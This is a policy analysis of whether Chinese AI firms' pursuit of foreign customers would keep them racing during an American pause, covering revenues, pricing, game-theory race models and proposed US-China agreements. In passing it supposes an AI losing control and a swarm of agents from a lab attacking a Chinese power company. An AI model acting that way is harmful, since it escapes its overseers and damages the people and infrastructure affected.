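A Chinese developer that cannot match the best American models may still have a strong reason to keep improving its own, because it wants customers abroad. In debates about American policy, people often argue from this that China will supply whatever chip or model America withholds.

People draw two conclusions from the claim that Chinese firms want to serve world markets. In disputes over export controls and limits on releases, they argue for continuing to sell, because refusing would lose the customer without making anyone safer. In the dispute over slowing down, they predict that Chinese developers would carry on through an American pause to win the customers Americans had neglected. The prediction needs much more evidence, because a company can be eager to sell cheap AI in Indonesia without training anything near the frontier.

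### Who says China will fill the gap

Nvidia has the most obvious interest in the claim. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that if American chips are not sold in a market, Huawei will take that market and use the income to build better chips. Nvidia sells more if the government believes him. David Sacks made much the same case from inside the White House. To him, winning meant a world that runs on American chips and software, so each export deal counted as a success for his policy.

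OpenAI has applied the idea to models. In August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since 2019, and Sam Altman told CNBC that without them the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open-source models. This explanation makes a commercial decision look good, but Altman probably meant it, because OpenAI did give away something of value.

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic warns that cheap, subsidised Chinese AI could spread around the world, but it also plays down China's achievements so far. It argues that companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open models than closed American ones, and that investors worry about how the Chinese developers will make money. The warning is about a possible future and the assessment is about last spring, so they are compatible. Both suit Anthropic, since the warning supports government help for American AI exports and the assessment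 suggests that the chip controls are working.

Chinese leaders have their own reasons for wanting foreign users, who bring Beijing goodwill and influence even if they never pay. Xi Jinping has urged other countries to embrace open-source AI and is courting poorer ones through the new cooperation organisation in Shanghai. His speeches are good evidence that the government wants people abroad to use Chinese AI, but little evidence of what it would give up to achieve that.

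### The June ban and the State Department's cable

On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month. According to *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Asian technology executives used the disruption to advertise their own products. European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence, and one of them, Christophe Grudler, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies.

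Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sent American diplomats a cable on 16 July with answers to such complaints. He told them to say that a pause on narrow uses, or a 30-day test before release, is not a kill switch, and that the government has no "magic button". (Trump had asked companies in June to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of cybersecurity tests.) Rubio also told them to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as rules that make American firms keep data or operations in the customer's country. They were to promote American AI to foreign governments as the best available, with the sales pitch "They build it. It's yours", and describe building a rival system from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

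The cable is good evidence that Washington feared losing foreign customers, but not that China was winning them. The passages Reuters quotes don't mention China, and the Europeans who complained wanted European systems. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the pitch was hard to sell because Trump has used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies.

A European company that fears a foreign government could cut it off has as much reason to avoid a service run from Beijing as an American one. But if it runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, neither Beijing nor Washington can switch the model off. Rubio's cable contains no good response to this advantage, since the strongest American models are closed.

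The ban was too short to show how many customers would have moved, but it does show that a Chinese substitute may not be as good as the model it replaces. In August, two months after the ban, Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of reviewing code and finding flaws. It admitted that the model was worse at exploiting those flaws, which is harder, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). A customer who wanted Mythos in June for its most advanced abilities could not have replaced it with a Chinese model.

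### Low prices and free models

Chinese developers usually charge far less than American ones. In December 2025, DeepSeek charged 42 cents per million output tokens for its V3.2 model, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 times as much.

Prices per token exaggerate the saving from using Chinese models, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job, or fail and have to start again. The American testing body CAISI calculated in September 2025 that a small OpenAI model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI was hardly neutral, but it was right to compare the cost of finished work.

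It is harder to establish whether the low prices depend on state subsidies. Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power for training, according to American Affairs. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These are large sums for a small start-up, but even Hangzhou's largest voucher would have covered only about 1% of the roughly $96 million that the developer MiniMax spent on providing its services in the first half of 2026.

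So far, the visible subsidy for cheap Chinese AI comes mostly from investors, as it does for American companies that sell at a loss. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July from a share sale and a bond issue, and Zhipu raised about HK$31 billion from investors the same month. The state may also help in ways that are harder to measure, such as cheap electricity or investment by public funds.

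Zhipu has also stopped competing on low prices alone. 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, reports that between the start of the year and the end of August the company roughly doubled the average price of its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Customers still used more than 40 times as many tokens. Zhipu then released a lighter model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. It seems to want to charge high prices to customers who need its best model and attract large numbers of customers with the cheaper one.

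Giving models away is part of the same business, because developers can then sell users help with installing and running the software, as Kyle Chan of Brookings explains. But any hosting company can run a free model and keep the customer. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 this year and used the American host Fireworks to run it. Moonshot said this was an authorised commercial partnership. A smaller user of the same model might have paid a host but not Moonshot.

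Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are already moving away from open source and keeping their best models private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly two months after Anthropic made the claim, so the Chinese industry has not settled on one approach. Publishing weights helps a little-known developer find users, but there is less reason to do it once enough of them are paying.

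### Downloads and traffic

Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, according to Brookings. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, put the Chinese share of downloads at about 17% for the year to August 2025 and the American share at just under 16%. The rest went to models from individuals, international groups or other countries. Developers also upload more new models adapted from Chinese originals than from American ones.

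Download counts record requests for a file, so they are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. One company's servers may download the same model thousands of times during automatic tests, while another company downloads it once and serves a million people. Small models that run on a laptop are also downloaded far more often than large ones that need a data centre. Most importantly, the counts leave out closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which account for most of American developers' business. China leads on Hugging Face partly because the strongest American companies hardly compete there.

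Traffic on model-routing services is better evidence because it measures use. OpenRouter, the best known, lets a developer send requests to hundreds of models through one account. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in 2025. Chinese open models rose from about 1% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged about 13% over the year. In February 2026, Chinese news outlets reported that Chinese models had passed American ones on the site for the first time.

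OpenRouter's customers like to switch models, so they are more sensitive to price than most. Large companies usually buy directly from a developer or through their cloud provider, and those requests don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Free trials can also push a new model up the rankings for a few weeks.

Token counts are also a poor guide to income. If Chinese and American models each generated half the tokens on such a site, at prices as far apart as DeepSeek's and Anthropic's in December 2025, the Chinese models would bring in less than 2% of the revenue. Real prices vary too much for this to be an estimate of actual sales, but it shows how a developer can lead a traffic table and still earn very little.

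### How 80% of some start-ups became 80% of all of them

Articles and speeches on this subject often claim that 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. The figure goes back to a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which The Economist quoted in August 2025. He said there was an 80% chance that the start-ups that came to his firm were using a Chinese open-source model.

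Casado later explained that he meant only the start-ups that use open models, which he thought were 20% to 30% of the total. Eighty per cent of that is 16% to 24% of all start-ups. People who applied the 80% figure to all start-ups therefore overstated the Chinese share by a factor of three to five.

Even the corrected figure comes from one investor's impression of the companies that pitch to him, not from a survey. A start-up could count as a user if it gave a Chinese model one small task and used Claude for everything else. Andreessen Horowitz has also campaigned against rules that would restrict open models. One in five would still be a remarkable share for Chinese developers that few Americans had heard of a year earlier. Chan gives no percentage, writing only that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups prefer to build on Chinese models.

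### What MiniMax and Zhipu earn

MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January, so they now have to publish their financial results. Those results are the best available evidence on Chinese AI sales abroad, because a foreign customer who pays for a model shows more interest than one who downloads it for free.

The table draws on MiniMax's company announcement (2026), 李 for Zhipu, and Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* for the annualised figures. I converted Zhipu's results from yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

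| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | $117 million | $142 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 283% | 400% |
| Gross margin | 17.9% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | $297 million | $317 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $293 million | $292 million |
| Annual recurring revenue, August 2026 | $800 million | $1.6 billion |

MiniMax earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, or 60.8% of its revenue (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*). A year earlier, the figure was $21.9 million, or 71.8%. MiniMax is certainly serious about foreign customers, but its mainland sales grew more than fivefold over that year, while sales outside the mainland more than tripled.

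Revenue from "outside mainland China" includes sales in Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as Europe and America, and it comes from very different products. More than a third of MiniMax's total revenue comes from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo, and spending on short videos is not evidence of demand for a frontier language model. The rest comes mainly from companies and developers who use its models.

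Zhipu's foreign sales are harder to judge. 李's account of the results breaks revenue down by product but gives no figure for sales abroad. According to Ekonomim, Zhipu told investors that it was exploring partnerships with global cloud providers, which would install its open models locally and share the revenue. Zhipu therefore wants to sell abroad but has yet to show how much it can sell through such partnerships.

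Neither company has yet earned the annualised sums in the last row over a full year. Companies usually calculate such figures by multiplying recent monthly revenue by twelve, and they can choose what to include. Doubling MiniMax's first-half revenue gives about $233 million, less than a third of the $800 million it announced in August. Zhipu's annualised figure is more than five times what its first half implies. Growth over the summer probably explains much of the difference, since MiniMax says customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January.

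Even at face value, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is $2.4 billion. The Standard puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July, about 27 times as much. Zhipu's half-year sales were about 30% below analysts' expectations, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger and may earn more from AI abroad, but their AI sales are mixed in with cloud computing and advertising.

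### Contracts, and deals that nobody counts

Some well-known American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that its customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Zhipu has also sought government customers. OpenAI, which was itself selling AI systems to governments, warned in June 2025 that Zhipu had offices in Britain, the Middle East and Southeast Asia and was offering states similar systems of their own.

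Surveys of large companies suggest that Airbnb is unusual. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed about 500 American businesses in late 2025 and estimated that Chinese open models accounted for about 1% of their AI use. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and American companies are probably more wary of Chinese software than those in Brazil or Malaysia. But the gap between Menlo's 1% and the nearly 30% on OpenRouter is too wide for Menlo's financial interest to explain. The two studies mostly looked at different kinds of customer.

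Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that Anthropic had almost never lost a contract to a Chinese model. He was in a position to know about contracts Anthropic competed for, but not about a company that compared prices, downloaded Qwen and never contacted Anthropic. American developers can therefore lose customers to Chinese models even while their sales teams report that they rarely face a Chinese competitor.

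### Huawei chips abroad

The claim that China will fill any gap is weakest for AI chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would be the first outside China to run a national AI project on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them by 2026. Sacks took this as confirmation of his warnings. Within a day or so, the minister's office withdrew the remarks, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

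That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed any deals. By comparison, a large American cluster at the time had 100,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that most or all of Huawei's output that year would stay in China.

These reports show that Huawei wants to export, but people often quote them as if it already had. An offer or a minister's announcement makes news immediately, while it can take a year to find out whether anyone installed the chips. Foreign buyers also have to consider the US government's warning in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break its export rules.

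Huawei has little reason to export many chips while Chinese developers want more than it can make. Its total output, measured in computing power, is a few per cent of Nvidia's. If the US government stopped Nvidia from selling to a Gulf country, Huawei might supply a small, prestigious project there, but it could not replace a large Nvidia order without leaving its Chinese customers short of chips.

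### Why more foreign demand may go unmet

Chinese developers also have trouble serving the customers they already have. Zhipu admitted that a shortage of computing power limits its growth and that its service gets worse at busy times. Letting foreign clouds host its models would avoid this problem, because the clouds would supply the chips. The November US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies may complicate such deals, depending on how officials interpret it.

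The chip shortage could ease sooner for serving customers than for training models. Huawei's chips have been hard to train on, but Zhipu says it already runs GLM-5.3-Flash for customers on a cluster of about 100,000 Chinese chips. If other developers can do the same, they will be able to sell many more cheap models without getting any closer to the frontier.

Distrust also limits Chinese developers' reach abroad. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices soon afterwards, and South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months. Most of these measures concerned the app, which sends users' data to China. They did not stop local companies from running DeepSeek's weights on their own computers, which keeps the data in-house. So bans hurt Chinese developers' revenue from paid services more than they hurt the spread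 of their free models.

Some of the limits come from Beijing. Chan reports that after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Chinese officials restricted imports to protect domestic chipmakers. This suggests that Beijing put protecting those chipmakers ahead of helping AI developers serve foreign customers.

Beijing seems to want Chinese AI to spread abroad as long as the talent, companies and key technology stay under its control. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore, and in April the economic planning commission blocked the deal. Some DeepSeek staff have had to hand in their passports. The export controls on AI that China introduced in October leave room for open-weight releases but let officials stop other transfers.

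### From wanting customers to refusing to slow down

If Chinese companies want foreign customers as badly as anyone claims, they would certainly keep selling during an American slowdown. Whether they would also keep training more capable models depends on what those customers want to buy.

Many customers want a cheap model that works. Chesky's reason for choosing Qwen was not that it was the best model in the world. Demand for Chinese models has grown because they cost less than closed American ones, as The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* also found. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says the long-term competition is as much about delivering intelligence cheaply to more people as about building more powerful models. A developer with that strategy could use an American pause to cut its costs and sign up customers.

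A developer could also improve its products without a new pretraining run. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 completes over 50% more coding tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2, although the two have the same design and number of parameters. The improvement came from more post-training. This weakens the idea that commercial ambition forces developers to build ever larger models. It also means a developer that paused pretraining could still produce a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, model.

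Selling abroad can even hinder frontier research, because chips used to serve foreign customers are unavailable for training, and Chinese developers have a limited supply. Foreign sales would bring in money, but money does not help much if export controls prevent developers from buying more chips.

On the other hand, an American pause could make it more profitable to catch up. A new model now loses much of its value within months because a better one appears. Suppose a developer spends $300 million to match the best American model, then earns $40 million a month from it, after running costs, until its customers switch to the next American release. If they switch after six months, the developer earns $240 million, which is $60 million less than it spent. If American companies release nothing better for a year, it earns $480 million, which is $180 million more than it spent.

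The profit depends on having few competitors. If several Chinese developers reached the same level and a price war halved monthly income, a full year would bring in only $240 million, and the developer would lose money again. This is realistic, because China's AI companies are already cutting prices to take customers from one another. American companies could also lower the prices of their existing models.

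Customers currently pay for very little of the research. MiniMax earned $21 million in gross profit in the first half of the year and spent $297 million on research and development. Investors cover the difference, and they watch Chinese competitors as closely as American ones. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Zhipu's share price fell from its June peak as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other new models raised the standard. J.P. Morgan's analysts don't expect Zhipu to make even an adjusted profit until 2028. Until then, it has to persuade shareholders that it is keeping up with Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, whatever American developers do.

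Hajdari argues that a country whose models have almost caught up is unlikely to agree to slow down. Domestic competition probably gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to continue than foreign sales do, though that competition would matter less if Beijing required them all to slow down together.

Foreign customers might make such a requirement easier to enforce, because their governments can set conditions on sales in their countries. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers, including Chinese companies, to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models they offer in Europe. The threat of losing a market would matter most to companies like MiniMax, which gets three-fifths of its revenue from outside mainland China, and least to developers whose foreign users download their models for free.

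## What Chinese developers would do under different kinds of American restraint

Commercial pressure gives Chinese companies a reason to keep developing AI during an American slowdown, but Beijing could leave them alone, push them to go faster or hold them back. Its choice depends on how China's leaders weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the rewards of winning the race, and on what they expect America to do.

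### A race with two players

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how two countries would compete to build superintelligence. Most of the team work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Another member, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

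Each country either races or pauses, and one of them eventually wins. The result for each is a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Four quantities decide what each country should do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. At zero, the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, is how much it hurts to come second. At 1, the loser gets nothing. At 0, a safe loss is as good as a safe win.
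- The cost of losing control is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. A cost of 2 means that it is twice as bad.
- Uncertainty about the prize reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take. The less doubt there is, the more surely the leader wins.

A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing has no such risk. The team based the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. "Pausing" here means taking every precaution and going more slowly, so a country that pauses can still build superintelligence first. This is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a halt in training.

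The four quantities determine which of four situations the countries end up in. In Safe Harmony, both fear a catastrophe enough to pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure the other would, but not otherwise. In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the trailing one races. Bessent's objection to an American pause is that it would lead to Subversion.

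### What would make the laggard stop

To see how Subversion arises, suppose that the winner takes everything (an advantage of 1), the harm from losing control is 2, the gap is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.1. The gap and the uncertainty have no natural units, so this example doesn't describe the real United States and China.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning, calculated as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty)). If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%.

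A laggard that wins by racing has an 85% chance of getting 1 and a 15% chance of getting −2, or 0.55 on average. Sprinting past a paused leader is therefore worth 0.38 × 0.55, or 0.21, compared with 0.12 for pausing. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the laggard's second.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

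The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does.

A laggard that fears catastrophe more will pause if the leader does. Once the harm it assigns to losing control passes about 3.6, it prefers pausing to sprinting past a paused leader, but until that harm reaches about 16, it still races if the leader races. Pausing while the leader races lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 14.6%, whereas pausing alongside the leader eliminates it. If China feared losing control to this degree, an American pause would therefore lead it to pause too.

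The laggard would also stop at the original cost of 2 if the winner's advantage fell below about two-thirds. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column that applies the model to Amodei's September essay, notes that Trump and Bessent talk as if the advantage were at its maximum. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, similarly criticizes the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins as part of a zero-sum story popular in Washington. If Chinese leaders believed it too, they would have more reason to sprint.

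The column classes Amodei's essay as "a Subversion document" because he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to shut it out. It objects that the laggard stops when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This holds in the model, where a wider gap makes sprinting more tempting. If the gap doubles to 0.4, the cost needed to deter the laggard rises from 3.6 to 4.1, because a laggard that far behind has almost no chance of winning safely. But its chance of winning by sprinting also falls, from 38% to 8%. Export controls could therefore make a Chinese sprint more likely but less dangerous to America.

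### Why a country is not one player

Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. The countries choose only once, can only race or pause, and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. The contest also ends when the first superintelligence appears, although in practice the loser might go on to build its own.

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, which is its most important omission for China. The Party leadership might fear losing control of AI enough to want a pause, but the managers of Z.ai (Zhipu) have to think about what happens if they stop and Moonshot doesn't. Racing could win them customers and the next round of investment, while the whole world would share the harm if something went badly wrong. So a company may have good reason to race even when its government would rather pause. The Chinese government can settle this by giving an order,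 but without one, companies will follow their own incentives.

A Chinese leadership that decided to race might not be able to speed up immediately, as countries do in the model, because it would need more chips and most Chinese developers already use all they can get. It could take chips from customers and smaller laboratories and give them to one or two developers, but the companies that lost them would resist.

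Real races also give the players time to react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes this by having two players compete over at least five rounds. In each round, a player moves one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units of experimental money, but the winner may lose its earnings in a setback, with a probability that depends on how many unsafe choices it made. In the experiment, falling behind drove players to take risks.

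That fits the idea that whoever is behind takes more risks. But in the experiment a setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI that escaped control could ruin both sides, so the experiment leaves out the strongest reason for two rivals to stop together. The experiment also suggests a danger for pacing. If American companies slowed and Chinese ones drew ahead, the Americans would be behind and might take more risks themselves.

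### Short delays, and what happened this autumn

Under both outside accounts, a voluntary American delay of a few weeks would change little in China. Those who expect China to press ahead think the opening would be too small for Beijing to change course, and that Chinese companies would keep working and gain a few weeks at most. Race sceptics think Beijing would ignore the delay because it has other priorities, and that the companies would carry on for the sake of their customers and investors.

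The American pauses since August are the nearest thing to a test.

| 2026 | American restraint | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training after the summer's break-ins, then largely resume | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and releases it in stages |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | No major developer joins the calls for a slowdown, which two ministries condemn |
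| October | Anthropic tells investors that it has postponed a pretraining run | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash comes within 3% of the best American model on one set of tests |
| November | Anthropic puts off pretraining its next models until January | Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 but misses its date for GLM-5.5; Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best Chinese model |

Chinese developers did not stop. But a model released in November reflects decisions its developer made months earlier, so most of these releases can't be responses to the pauses. If a Chinese laboratory decided in September to start a bigger training run, the resulting model might not appear until well into 2027.

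The pauses also gave Chinese developers little to exploit. They were partial, no outsider could confirm them, and American companies kept releasing models throughout. Kimi K3 fell in the rankings behind those models, and a Chinese executive who had watched that happen would not have concluded that America had slowed down.

The crackdowns on distillation and on rented computing power came in the same months. If Chinese progress slows this winter, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to American restraint and how much to American restrictions.

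A sprint would have left some signs even in so short a time. A developer might have brought forward a training run or moved chips away from paying customers, or the government might have concentrated computing power in one laboratory. No reports of such moves have appeared, which is slight evidence against the idea that China is waiting for a chance to sprint. No Chinese developer has gone beyond staged releases and similar precautions to announce a delay in training for safety reasons, which is equally slight evidence against the hope that restraint spreads by example.

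### A speed limit that binds only Americans

Amodei's proposed law would be easier for Chinese developers to plan around. They couldn't see inside an American laboratory, but they could read in the statute that the laboratory must wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successor.

If an American generation of models now takes six months and all work on the next one stops during the wait, American progress would slow by between a quarter and a third. By the earlier catch-up calculation, if China starts six months behind and half of its progress depends on American progress, it would catch up in three to four years. In practice it would take longer, because some American work would continue during the wait.

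On the press-ahead account, Beijing would use those years to help its developers. It might relax its approval rules, as it did when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and direct scarce chips to the strongest developers. Sceptics would expect Beijing to make no special effort. Carnegie's theory of Chinese regulation even predicts stricter rules as the gap closes and the government becomes more confident.

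Either way, the companies would probably continue at whatever speed their chips allowed. They might also gain an advantage, because the wait, in the form Amodei describes, would stop an American company from using its new model in research but not from selling access to it. A Chinese developer with an account could then distil the model or use it to write research code while its American maker was still waiting. Better protection against distillation would help, but a programmer asking for ordinary code is hard to tell apart from any other customer.

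According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that believes in racing tries to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its rivals. Amodei has given up the first priority but still wants to slow rivals. Beijing has focused on the effort to slow rivals in its replies, so it would probably describe even a law that bound only Americans as part of a plan to contain China. That makes an official gesture in return unlikely as long as the law comes with tighter chip controls.

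### A long pause by America alone

Race sceptics and people who think China would press ahead disagree most about a long pause by the United States alone, but both should expect Chinese companies to keep developing AI in the first months. DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, Z.ai's shareholders want better models, and neither would have a reason to stop unless Beijing ordered it.

The two accounts differ on what would happen once Chinese models came close to American ones. On the press-ahead account, China's leaders would see a chance to take first place, gather the country's chips into a few clusters and tell the laboratories to overtake the Americans. If the sceptics are right, the leaders would be content with models good enough for factories and robots. Chinese laboratories would then progress more slowly as they ran out of American results to follow, and some would compete on price.

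If the United States paused training, it would still own its data centres and could use them to resume. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in favour of a slowdown, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Washington could announce in advance that the pause would end if a Chinese model came within, say, three months of the best American one. American testers could easily check this for the models that Chinese developers publish, but would miss one that a developer kept for its own research. Restarting would also take time, so the threshold would have to allow for that delay.

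Rendall and colleagues warn that such a shift in position can cause fear. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government that thinks the balance of power is about to turn against it may also be quicker to attack in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race, which are war, defeat and loss of control. A one-sided American pause would directly reduce the danger of losing control, at least in American laboratories, but its effect on the risk of war is less clear. Beijing would have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough if it believed in the pause, while Washington would have more reason for fear with every month that Chinese models improved. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety both by itself and through cooperation,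 and to avoid provoking a race, but they don't argue for a one-sided pause of this length.

Opponents of unilateral restraint can cite the Soviet response when the United States gave up biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced the weapons and limited American research to defence. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning them, but it then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the government in Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

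The case shows that when one country renounces a weapon, a rival may not follow, and can hide a large programme for years if a treaty provides no inspections. It doesn't show that the renunciation caused the programme, because the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. It also isn't clear that the United States lost by renouncing them. Nixon could give them up with little risk because America had nuclear weapons. If the dominance doctrine is right about AI, nothing comparable would protect a country that gave up the lead.

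Unlike a secret germ factory, a secret AI programme would need tens of thousands of scarce chips that could otherwise earn money from customers, and many engineers who are used to publishing their work. China could probably hide one for a while, but doing so would badly hurt the industry it is trying to build.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements with China

A limit on both countries would change Chinese developers' incentives most. If Beijing enforced it on every Chinese developer, Z.ai could slow down without losing ground to Moonshot or Anthropic. The companies would probably obey, as Ant Group and Alibaba did when regulators acted against them.

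Accounts differ on whether the Chinese state would enforce an agreement with the United States. Those who expect China to press ahead think Beijing would use the talks to ask for chips, sign terms that barely constrained it and cheat on the rest. Sceptics of that view think Beijing would bargain seriously over terms that applied equally to both countries. Some Chinese experts have already accepted limits on AI systems that can rewrite their own goals.

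In his September essay, Amodei arranged possible agreements with China in four steps, which HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* sets out for readers in Hong Kong:

1. The countries ban plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They test models in the same way before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. They put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
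4. They limit the pace of AI worldwide, or pause it.

The second step is the most practical, because both governments can already test any model they can buy or download. American officials have tested DeepSeek's models without an agreement. A treaty would add access to finished models before their release and common standards for judging them. It would not cover how a company uses a model in its own research.

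### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have little experience negotiating over AI. Their officials first met for a dialogue on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, according to the *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, drafted with OpenAI's Astra model. Bishop wants quarterly meetings in a neutral country, under Bessent and Vice-premier He Lifeng, on dangers that neither side can prevent alone, but he doubts that the politics will allow them.

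The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September go some way in this direction, and Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his November essay. But the dialogue includes no limit on training, and Bessent and He apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI at the Apec summit in November. Two months is too soon to say the dialogue has failed, but nobody can yet count on it to produce a limit before the next generation of models arrives.

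The incident channel may be useful sooner. If a swarm of agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of war. But companies and governments don't like to report their own failures. Even with the shared definitions that Gong Ke proposed, the channel will work only if each side expects the other not to use its reports for propaganda.

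People who want the dialogue to do more disagree about whether slowing down or preparing verification should come first. The Korea Times article proposes slowing down first and using the time to build checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous abilities and joint monitoring of incidents. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draw up guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them, so that governments can set a limit when they need one. The Center for American Progress wants officials to discuss pacing itself now. It is easier to win support in Washington for preparing verification first, since that commits nobody to slowing down, but the models may improve faster than the inspectors' methods.

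### Why self-improvement is hard to inspect

Amodei compares his third step with SALT, the American–Soviet talks that produced limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. The New Indian Express column points out the weakness in this comparison. Satellites can count missile sites, but nobody can tell from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its own successor or answering users' questions.

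Even an inspector with inside access would have to decide what to measure. Benchmark scores are of little use once most models do well on the test. Counting the chips in a training run misses improvements that come from better methods, such as the extra post-training behind GLM-5.3. METR needed inside access to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models on one kind of task, and Anthropic was cooperating. An inspector in a hostile country would also have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from people.

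Amodei thinks verifying any promise about pace depends mainly on evaluators who have the same access as employees. Under a treaty, they would have to work in Hangzhou as well as San Francisco. The New Indian Express column objects that an evaluator whom the company invites and contracts is not like a bank examiner, who works for the regulator. Verification would be harder between rivals, because anyone who can see enough to measure how quickly a laboratory's methods improve can probably also describe those methods to a competitor. Beijing and Washington would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying, sometimes correctly.

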